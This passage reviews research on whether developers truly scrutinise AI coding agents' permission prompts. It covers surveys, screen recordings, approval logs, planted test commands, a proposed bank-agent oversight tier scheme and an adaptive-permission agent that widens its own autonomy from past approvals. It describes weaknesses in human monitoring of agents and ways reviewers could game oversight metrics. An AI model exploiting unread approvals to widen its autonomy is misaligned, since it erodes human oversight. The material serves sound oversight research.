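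Wu and colleagues discarded most of the 583 responses they received. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had similar problems, including five in which the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. The completion times of the social-media responses fell into a fast group and a slow group, so the researchers fitted a mixture model, described in the section on dwell time, and excluded the 251 that had taken less than 13 minutes. They removed seven more after a manual review. The survey's results therefore depend partly on the assumption that people who answered very quickly had not read the questions properly, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have removed some valid responses.

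The surveyed developers rated how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If answers about the seven types were unrelated, the overall figure would be at least 81%, even with a share of only 21% for each type (1 − 0.79⁷). The actual figure is lower because the same developers tended to skip close review for several types.

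Many developers who say they review code carefully also say they often approve agents' actions without looking closely. Of 202 respondents, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among these careful reviewers, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful reviewers could be considerably less likely than the others to approve actions this way, or somewhat more likely.

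Wu and colleagues explain that reviewing code differs from approving actions. A code reviewer examines a finished change and can return to it later, whereas a person approving an action has to predict its effects, often in the middle of other work, and those effects may never appear in the code. A developer could check every line of a bug fix without learning that the agent had read a file of passwords while writing it. Records of how carefully a team reviews code are therefore poor evidence of how carefully it approves actions.

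Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve actions without close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before approving. That can't fully explain the result for sensitive files, because reading a file produces no diff. People who inspect diffs may be more careful in general. Only six of the 76 combinations of review habit and action type that the researchers tested showed a clear association, so these results need confirmation.

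### Developers who knew about incidents

Most respondents (147 of 201) knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as code with a password written into it. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns.

Of the 147 people who knew of incidents, 103 (70%) approved actions without close review, compared with 20 of the 46 people (43%) in the other group. The first group was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to do so. Wu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.02 (95% interval 1.46 to 6.38), which is larger because it compares the odds in each group, 103 to 44 and 20 to 26, rather than the percentages.

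People who use agents heavily might hear about more incidents and also approve more actions. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for how they were recruited. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76 (1.32 to 5.78). This makes heavy use a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because two daily users may answer very different numbers of prompts.

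Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may pay less attention to approvals because they monitor the agent's work instead. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Repeated prompts may also have worn down people's attention. The survey can't test either explanation because it measured neither attention nor the number of prompts. However, developers in the survey who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. This is some evidence that people who look less closely at prompts don't make up for it elsewhere.

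Causation could also run the other way, because someone who approves actions without looking is more likely to see an agent do something alarming. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the approval habit or the knowledge of incidents came first. Either way, the survey doesn't support the idea that telling developers about incidents will make them read prompts more closely.

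### Which requests people say they read

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were common. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. These add up to more than 100% because at least one person chose more than one answer. Many also said they looked only at certain parts of a request, with 31.8% checking which file it named and 25.2% focusing on the command or title.

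A person can truthfully give several of these answers because they treat different requests differently. 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges (see the section on approval rates). The table describes a hypothetical developer who does this.

| Type of request | Prompts | Read carefully | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files or running tests | 90 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
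| Writing, deleting or gaining privileges | 10 | 8 | 3 | 70% |
| All requests | 100 | 17 | 3 | 97% |

This developer approves 97% of requests. They carefully read only 17% of all requests, but 80% of the riskier ones. They could truthfully tell a researcher that they usually approve by default and that they check deletions carefully. Routine requests outnumber riskier ones nine to one, so they largely determine the overall approval rate.

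The 76.6% doesn't show that most people behave this way. "More carefully" is a comparison, so someone who spends one second on a deletion and half a second on everything else could choose that answer. The question also grouped writing files, which coding agents do constantly, with deleting them and gaining privileges, so the answers can't show which of these gets the extra attention.

Answers also depended on the wording of the question. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but didn't say they read carefully. Some may have meant that they set strict limits in advance or always checked the file name. Others may have agreed because the statement was flattering.

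The survey and the interviews differed in a similar way. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The two groups contained different people, which may explain some of the gap, but an interviewer can also ask follow-up questions that make a person reconsider a confident first answer.

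### METR's screen recordings

The closest comparison between what developers said and what they did comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and chose at random whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude models from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

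At the end, the developers answered a survey question about how they had read the AI-generated code they included in their work. They could answer that they only checked its outputs, typically skimmed it, or typically read every line. Three-quarters said they typically read every line.

Most developers also recorded their screens, and paid labellers noted what the developers were doing to within about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output.

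That could be enough time to read every line. The usable recordings, including those without AI, averaged 68 minutes, and 9% of that is about six minutes. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked at one 25-line section labelled as AI-written for about 40 seconds. At that pace, a developer could read about 225 lines in six minutes, though developers in METR's recordings spent some of that time editing the code.

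The 9% may also miss some of the reading that developers did. The labelling instructions put looking at diffs in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, under a general Git category, so a developer who checked the AI's code that way just before saving it might not have counted as reviewing AI output. The survey question covered only code that developers used, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Someone who glanced at a suggestion and rejected it could truthfully say that they read every line they used.

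The recordings are therefore compatible with the developers' answers but don't confirm them. A stronger test would check whether developers who said they read every line spent longer reviewing than those who said they skimmed.

The developers were clearly wrong about whether AI saved them time. They estimated afterwards that it had reduced the time their tasks took by 20%, but Becker and colleagues found that AI had increased that time by 19%.

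The 19% also came from the developers' own reports, because they noted how long they had spent on each task after finishing it. These reports contradicted their general impression at the end, which is a reason to ask people about a specific, recent event rather than about what they usually do. The contradiction is weaker evidence that the developers were wrong about reading every line, because they only had to remember how they had read the code, whereas estimating the effect of AI meant imagining how long the same work would have taken without it.

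Even reports on individual tasks have become less reliable as people run several agents at once. In a larger follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Some found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. The study measured productivity rather than how much developers read, but a survey that asked how long people spent checking an agent would face the same difficulty, since a developer who glances at the agent's output between emails has no clear start or end to report.

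### Asking right after the click

Wu and colleagues surveyed people about the past month or their most recent typical month of work. A developer who answers 30 prompts a day for 20 days would have to sum up 600 decisions in a word such as "often". Experience sampling avoids this by asking people about a decision they have just made.

Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018), in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, used this method with more than 6,000 people who had just seen a real security warning in Chrome or Firefox. They asked people why they had obeyed the warning or gone past it. People gave many reasons that varied with the situation, and the researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions. The telemetry that Akhawe and Felt analysed could not have shown these reasons.

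The finding by Reeder and colleagues is a reason not to assume that habituation explains most unread approvals of agent actions. But habituation may matter more for agents than for browsers, because an agent can prompt a user more often in an afternoon than a browser warns most people in a year.

*Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) combined experience sampling with logs to study the prompts in which websites ask to send notifications or to use a person's location, microphone or camera. Over 28 days, telemetry from more than 100 million Chrome installations showed that people ignored 42.7% of these prompts, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%. Harbach also questioned 25,706 people immediately after a prompt. Most gave at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, even when they had ignored or dismissed the prompt. An analyst with only the telemetry might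 have concluded that most people weren't making a decision.

In the logs, people allowed 27.4% of location requests when they had clicked or typed on the page in the previous five seconds, compared with 9.0% when they had not. But their answers showed that recent interaction made no substantial difference to how sure they were of the website's reason for asking, or to how often they gave a rational reason for their own decision. The higher rate is therefore not good evidence that they better understood why the website was asking.

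Experience sampling also has weaknesses. Someone who clicked by reflex can make up a sensible reason when asked. People who click past prompts probably also click past surveys, so the least attentive users may be missing from the results. People can have a rational reason for their choice without reading the prompt, since someone who never wants notifications can refuse every request for them at a glance. Repeated questions could also make people read later prompts more carefully than usual.

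### Errors in answers and gaps in logs

Because people want to appear careful, the share who said they read requests carefully (47.7%) is probably too high, and the share who said they approve by default (20.6%) is probably too low. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues think the share who said they had become less careful over time (33.6%) is probably an underestimate. Forgetting may add to this bias, because people remember little about approvals they gave without thinking. Similarly, in an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers often said they had been more careful when their eye movements showed no clear sign of it.

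An admission of carelessness is therefore usually stronger evidence than a claim of being careful, so the 64% in the survey by Wu and colleagues is hard to explain as people trying to look good. But the figure doesn't measure carelessness exactly. Wu and colleagues note that approving without close review can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

People can also describe checks that happen outside the approval log. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed decided before starting whether a project's data was safe to share with an agent, and worried less about what the agent did afterwards. This developer's log might show only quick approvals, even though they had already made the decision that mattered most to them. Another interviewee asked a second agent to assess the first one's conclusions. In the survey, 52.3% said they checked the result after the agent finished.

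Some apparent conflicts arise because surveys count people while logs count events. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but Anthropic found that users interrupted about 5% to 9% of turns. Both can be true, because someone with a 5% chance of interrupting each turn has a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 100 turns.

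People's stated reasons for intervening also broadly match Anthropic's analysis of interruptions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Corrections and missing context were also the largest group of reasons in Anthropic's data, and dangerous commands were not among the main reasons listed. If dangerous commands are rare, a third of developers could have stopped one even if these cases are a tiny share of all interruptions.

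When an account and a log conflict, which is better evidence depends on what the person claims. If a developer says they read every command and the log shows them approving long, unfamiliar commands within half a second, the log is more believable. But the approval log can't disprove a claim that they tested the result in another window.

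## What would have to be measured to tell approval from scrutiny?

Researchers could train a model to recognise checking from existing telemetry alone. Mozannar and colleagues considered this for code completion. The 21 programmers in their study had labelled what they were doing in each part of their sessions, and a model trained on those labels could in principle label the sessions of hundreds of thousands of other Copilot users. But the researchers judged that they had too little labelled data to train a highly accurate model.

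They had far more data for the easier problem of predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. Two weeks of telemetry from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft contained about 169,000 displayed suggestions. The model's inputs included the programmer's previous actions, the length of the file, the length and text of the suggestion, the surrounding code, and Copilot's confidence. For programmers who were not in its training data, the best version predicted 81.0% of decisions correctly, barely better than the 78.9% it would have got by always predicting a rejection. The model was more useful for ranking. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, it scored the accepted one higher 77% of the time. On the roughly one-fifth of suggestions where it was most confident, it was right 97.6% of the time.

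A model can learn to predict acceptance because the keypress that records a person's choice provides the label. Reading produces no keypress, so someone has to label it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest letting programmers signal what they are doing with a keyboard shortcut. A coding agent could similarly offer "Allow, and I'll check later" beside "Yes", which would directly record when people put off checking, provided they chose the button that matched what they were doing.

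The programmers in the study had no label for accepting code with no plan to check it, which is the behaviour that matters most here, so a model could not learn to recognise it from more labels of the same kind. A model that is usually right can also be wrong about most of the prompts it marks as read. Suppose users read 15% of prompts, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those they read and 80% of those they didn't. Out of 1,000 prompts, it marks as read 120 of the 150 that users read and 170 of the 850 they didn't. Users therefore read only 120 of the 290 prompts marked as read, or 41%.

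An analyst who knows the error rates can still recover the overall share:

(0.29 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 15%.

Such a model could estimate how often people in a large group read their prompts, but it would be a poor basis for concluding that a particular developer didn't read a particular command. Even the group estimate depends on the study's error rates holding in ordinary work, where people are more tired and nobody is recording their screen.

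### What a bank would have to show

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists "which patterns in approval logs" show careful review as one of the questions researchers still need to answer. The paper, a working draft written with the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a standard document in which a bank states what one of its agents may do and gives evidence that the agent stays within those limits. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

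The draft sorts agents into tiers by how much they do without a person. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. A bank can't claim T2 merely because its software requires approval. If the logs show that people consistently approve actions by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

Hsu and colleagues ask for several kinds of evidence to support a T2 claim. In one of their examples, an agent processes loan applications and pauses before each write to the bank's systems. Suppose it misreads a payslip and proposes to record an income of $84,000 instead of $48,000.

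| Evidence | What it adds in this case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency (dwell time) | An approval after one second rules out a comparison with the payslip | A reviewer who took a minute may have been on the phone |
| Edit rate | A correction to $48,000 shows that the reviewer found the mistake | A reviewer makes no corrections when the figures are right |
| Rejection rate | A refusal shows that the reviewer is willing to stop the agent | The refusal may have had nothing to do with the income |
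| Display of the affected record and the consequences | The reviewer could have seen whose file would change and how the loan would be affected | The reviewer may not have looked |
| Sampled review quality | A second person checks some approved records against the payslips and finds errors the reviewer missed | The second person can make mistakes too |
| Intercepted test proposals | The bank knows the figure is wrong, so it can see whether the reviewer refuses it | Test errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |

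A careful reviewer will seldom edit or reject proposals from an agent that is nearly always right, although Hsu and colleagues expect substantive reviewers to edit some proposals and reject others. The measures in the last two rows of the table help because they compare the reviewer's decision with a correct answer.

The draft doesn't say how to sample review quality. A second person could recheck some of the decisions, which would give an estimate of the catch rate without planting errors. Suppose a reviewer approves 970 proposals and rejects 30. A second reviewer examines all 30 rejections and finds that 20 of the proposals were wrong, then examines a random 97 of the approvals and finds 2 wrong ones. That suggests about 20 wrong proposals among all 970 approvals, so the first reviewer caught about 20 out of 40, or 50%. The estimate is very rough because it rests on only two missed errors.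 The 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals runs from about 0.25% to 7%, which puts the catch rate between about 22% and 89%.

Real errors are scarce, but the bank can create as many planted proposals as it needs. Rechecking, however, covers the mistakes the agent actually makes, so each method makes up for a weakness in the other.

Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for these measures. They acknowledge that the link between the indicators and the tiers needs field testing, and they ask whether people who catch planted errors also respond well to unusual cases in real work.

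### A design for a coding agent

A software company could collect similar evidence about its own developers by combining the five records below, each chosen to cover a gap in the others.

The log first has to record who or what approved each action, with separate labels for a fresh click, a saved rule, a permission mode and an automated reviewer. The analysis then includes only the fresh clicks.

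The product then measures dwell time only for text that is new to that developer, and excludes time when another window is in front. It compares the exact text, so a first `git push --force` counts as new even if the developer has approved ordinary pushes all week. The log also stores the word count, so an analyst can check whether the developer had time to read the text at a plausible speed.

For a command such as `python3 setup.py`, the approval prompt includes a line that the developer can expand to see the script, and the log records whether they do. One unopened script is weak evidence, but if hardly anyone on a team ever opens an unfamiliar one, the team is approving those commands without knowing what they do. The command itself and its main effect should always stay visible, because hiding them to see who clicks would make the prompt worse.

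After a small random sample of decisions, the product immediately asks what the command would have done and offers four possible answers. The section on users' own accounts described the advantages of asking at once. A factual question has the further advantage that a person can't get it right just by wanting to appear careful. People who don't know will still guess correctly a quarter of the time, so if *c* is the share of correct answers, the share who knew is about

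(*c* − 0.25) / 0.75.

Finally, at random moments, the product displays a harmful command in place of a routine one. The harmful command never runs, whichever button the developer presses. The product asks its factual question, explains the test, and then displays the real command for the developer to approve or refuse. It also records how often the same developers refuse ordinary prompts.

The combination can separate failing to read a command from reading it and approving it anyway, which a catch rate alone can't do. Suppose the company runs 514 tests, each on a different developer, and 72 developers refuse the harmful command, a catch rate of 14%. Of the 442 who approve it, 150 (34%) correctly answer what it would have done. After the correction for guessing, an estimated 53 of them (about 12%) knew. If everyone who refused had also read the command, then 125 of the 514 developers (about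 24%) read it, and 72 of those 125 (58%) refused it.

A company with those results has two problems. Most developers aren't reading the prompts, so it could show fewer of them. But many of those who do read them still approve, so the company needs to find out whether the prompt fails to explain the danger or the developers assume that somebody else has made the command safe. From the 14% alone, the company couldn't tell how much each problem contributed.

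### How many tests are enough?

The number 514 comes from the usual formula for estimating a percentage. If the true catch rate is *p* and the company wants a 95% chance of landing within *e* of it, the number of independent tests it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*².

With *p* = 0.14, close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and *e* = 0.03, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1204 / 0.0009, or about 514 tests. To get within one point instead of three, the company needs nine times as many, about 4,600. The number also depends on the starting guess for *p*. A catch rate near 50% would require 1,068 tests for a three-point margin. A company that wants separate figures for early and late prompts needs a full set of tests for each.

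"Independent" in practice means one test per person. A company with fewer than 514 developers might want to test each of them several times, but two results from the same careful person tell it less than results from two different people. Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two results from one person are no more alike than results from two people, and 1 if each person always gives the same result. With *m* tests per person, the company has to multiply the total number of tests by

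1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Suppose a fifth of developers are careful and catch 50% of planted commands, while the rest catch 5%. The average catch rate is 14%. The variance between developers is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.45², or 0.0324, and dividing this by the total variance of 0.1204 gives a ρ of 0.27.

| Tests per person | People needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 514 | 514 |
| 2 | 327 | 654 |
| 5 | 214 | 1,070 |
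| 10 | 176 | 1,760 |

Testing each person ten times reduces the number of people needed by about two-thirds but more than triples the total number of tests. However often the company tests each person, it needs at least roughly 140 people (514 × 0.27), because a smaller group may happen to contain too many or too few careful developers.

The floor applies when the company wants to draw conclusions about developers in general. If it has 100 developers and wants to know only about those 100, it can test them all, so chance affects only how each person responds on the day, not who is included. In this example, four tests each would then be enough for the three-point margin.

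The formula also assumes that a person's chance of catching a test stays the same, but a developer who has just fallen for one will probably read the next few prompts more closely and may warn the rest of the team. Running more tests doesn't remove this bias. The company can estimate it by comparing people's first results with their later ones, and reduce it by spacing tests out. At one test per 200 prompts, a developer who answers 30 prompts a day would see a test about every seven working days.

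### What the measurements cost

Planted tests change the behaviour they measure, even in people who have not yet seen one. If the company announces the tests, developers may read prompts more carefully. If it doesn't, it is deceiving its staff, and they will find out at the first test. A company that plans to run tests permanently needs the catch rate with tests in place, and any extra care is a benefit. One that wants to know how people behave without tests could introduce them in randomly chosen teams first and compare dwell times on ordinary prompts with those of teams that haven't started. Developers could also become less careful if they start to assume that any alarming command is a test. The refusal rate for real dangerous commands would then matter more than the rate for planted ones, which is another reason to recheck a sample of ordinary decisions.

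A company might try to slow people down by disabling the "Yes" button for three seconds. This could help some of them, but it makes dwell time weaker evidence of whether they read the prompt. A developer who would have clicked after 0.6 seconds now clicks after 3.1, and appears to have had time to read a 12-word prompt. Logging attempts to click while the button is disabled would preserve some of the lost information. A cluster of approvals just after the button becomes active would also suggest that people were waiting rather than reading. The company would have to assign the delay at random and compare catch rates to find out whether it improves decisions.

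The more closely a product tracks attention, the more it becomes workplace surveillance. An eye tracker can show whether a developer looked at the command, but it also records every time they looked away. Hsu and colleagues accept that approval logs and planted tests need labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. A company could report results only for teams and delete individual records after a few weeks. It can't discard identities immediately, because calculating ρ requires knowing which results came from the same person. It could replace names with random codes, provided that managers can't look up whose code it is. Three tests are also too few to judge a developer by, since one who catches half of all tests in the long run would miss all three one time in eight.

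Any of these measures can also stop working once people's jobs depend on it. Reviewers can meet a required average of ten seconds per approval by waiting, a requirement to show edits by changing a comma, and a requirement to show rejections by refusing a command and approving the same command a minute later. Employers also have reasons to cheat. Hsu and colleagues note that banks and vendors benefit from a favourable classification, but the countermeasures Hsu and colleagues list include the same behavioural indicators that reviewers could game.

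Catch rates are harder to fake when an analyst also checks how often people refuse ordinary prompts, because refusing everything produces a perfect catch rate but stops the agent from working. A company could still choose tests that are easy to recognise. The draft's highest level of assurance calls for an independent assessor to run the tests, and its separate benchmark uses hidden scenarios that change over time. Using both for approval tests would make it harder for a company to pick tests that make it look good, or for staff to memorise them.

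### Pausing when the user looks away

Some products have acted on signs of attention instead of just recording them. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sensitive websites such as email. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

A pause of this kind prevents some unattended actions. It also makes the logged dwell times more accurate, because a 40-minute lunch break no longer looks like a 40-minute review. But the product detects only that the page is open and that someone has recently used the mouse or keyboard. A user looking at a phone could pass both checks by occasionally moving the mouse.

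The approach also suits some kinds of work better than others. A person sending an email through an agent may be willing to watch for a minute. A developer running three coding agents can keep only one in front, so the same rule would pause the other two and give the developer a strong reason to turn the feature off. A product could pause only actions that are hard to undo, which would let most coding work continue while the developer was elsewhere.

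### When approvals become permissions

The difference between approval and scrutiny matters more if a product uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. The agent scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how sensitive it is, the model's confidence, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the paper's demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 runs and appears only in a summary at the end of the session. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 runs but is marked for later inspection. The agent stops to ask only when the score is below 0.20. After each of the developer's decisions, it adjusts the weights used in the score.

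Hedwig also treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer prefers fewer check-ins, and no longer requires approval for low-risk plans. Anyone who approved prompts at Claude Code's overall rate would meet that threshold, whether or not they had read the prompts.

A run of approvals can't establish whether a person reads the prompts. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be someone who reads every prompt and approves 99% of them, or someone who approves everything unread. The first has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of approving ten prompts in a row, and the second is certain to. After ten approvals, the chance that the developer reads the prompts has fallen from 50% to 47%.

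Salerno and colleagues make this objection to adaptive permissions in general. They argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and should not by itself be taken to mean that the person wants the same decision in future. One of their interviewees described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. A system that learned from approvals given under that deadline would keep applying them after it had passed. But 31.8% of their survey respondents said that they pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable, and for them a long run of approvals may well reflect trust.

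Hedwig has some safeguards against drawing the wrong conclusion from approvals. It also considers how carefully the developer reviews changes, and it still requires approval for security-sensitive plans. The developer can set fixed rules that no amount of approval overrides, and can withdraw trust from one part of a project while keeping it for the rest. However, once Hedwig runs an action without asking, the developer has no more prompts for that action in which to correct a mistaken inference. They would have to notice the problem in the summary, and someone who stopped reading prompts may not read summaries either.

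The evaluation could not test for fatigue, because no people took part. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, generated 20 decisions for each, and replayed them three times to train Hedwig. It then made 11 changes to a small project. For the cautious developer, it stopped to ask six times, including all four times that a separate AI model considered necessary. For the permissive one, it asked four times, though none was necessary. The results show that Hedwig can respond to a history of decisions. But the invented developers never got tired or ran late, so each approval reflected a true preference by design.

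In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share in situations such as booking a flight. Their model predicted each person's other decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% for its most confident predictions. Accuracy was 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier decisions, and records from one to four requests raised it by 10.8%.

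These decisions are better evidence of preference than clicks made during other work, because deciding was the participants' whole task. But the accuracy figures measure agreement with what participants chose, and they often allowed too much or too little. A model can correctly predict such a mistake and repeat it on the person's behalf. The same participants might also decide differently at the end of a working day.

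Reducing prompts can still be a good idea when developers are fatigued. Before building Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced programmers. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A tired developer who approves every command without reading it may want fewer prompts but still want to be asked about some commands, and the clicks don't show which ones.

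After a developer has approved running the project's tests a dozen times, a product could ask whether to stop prompting for that exact command and state what the new rule would allow. It could also give less weight to approvals that came too quickly for the developer to have read a new command. Before widening a permission any further, it could plant one harmless test request of the same kind. If the developer approves that too, the product has a reason to keep the restriction, even though the log contains one more "accept".
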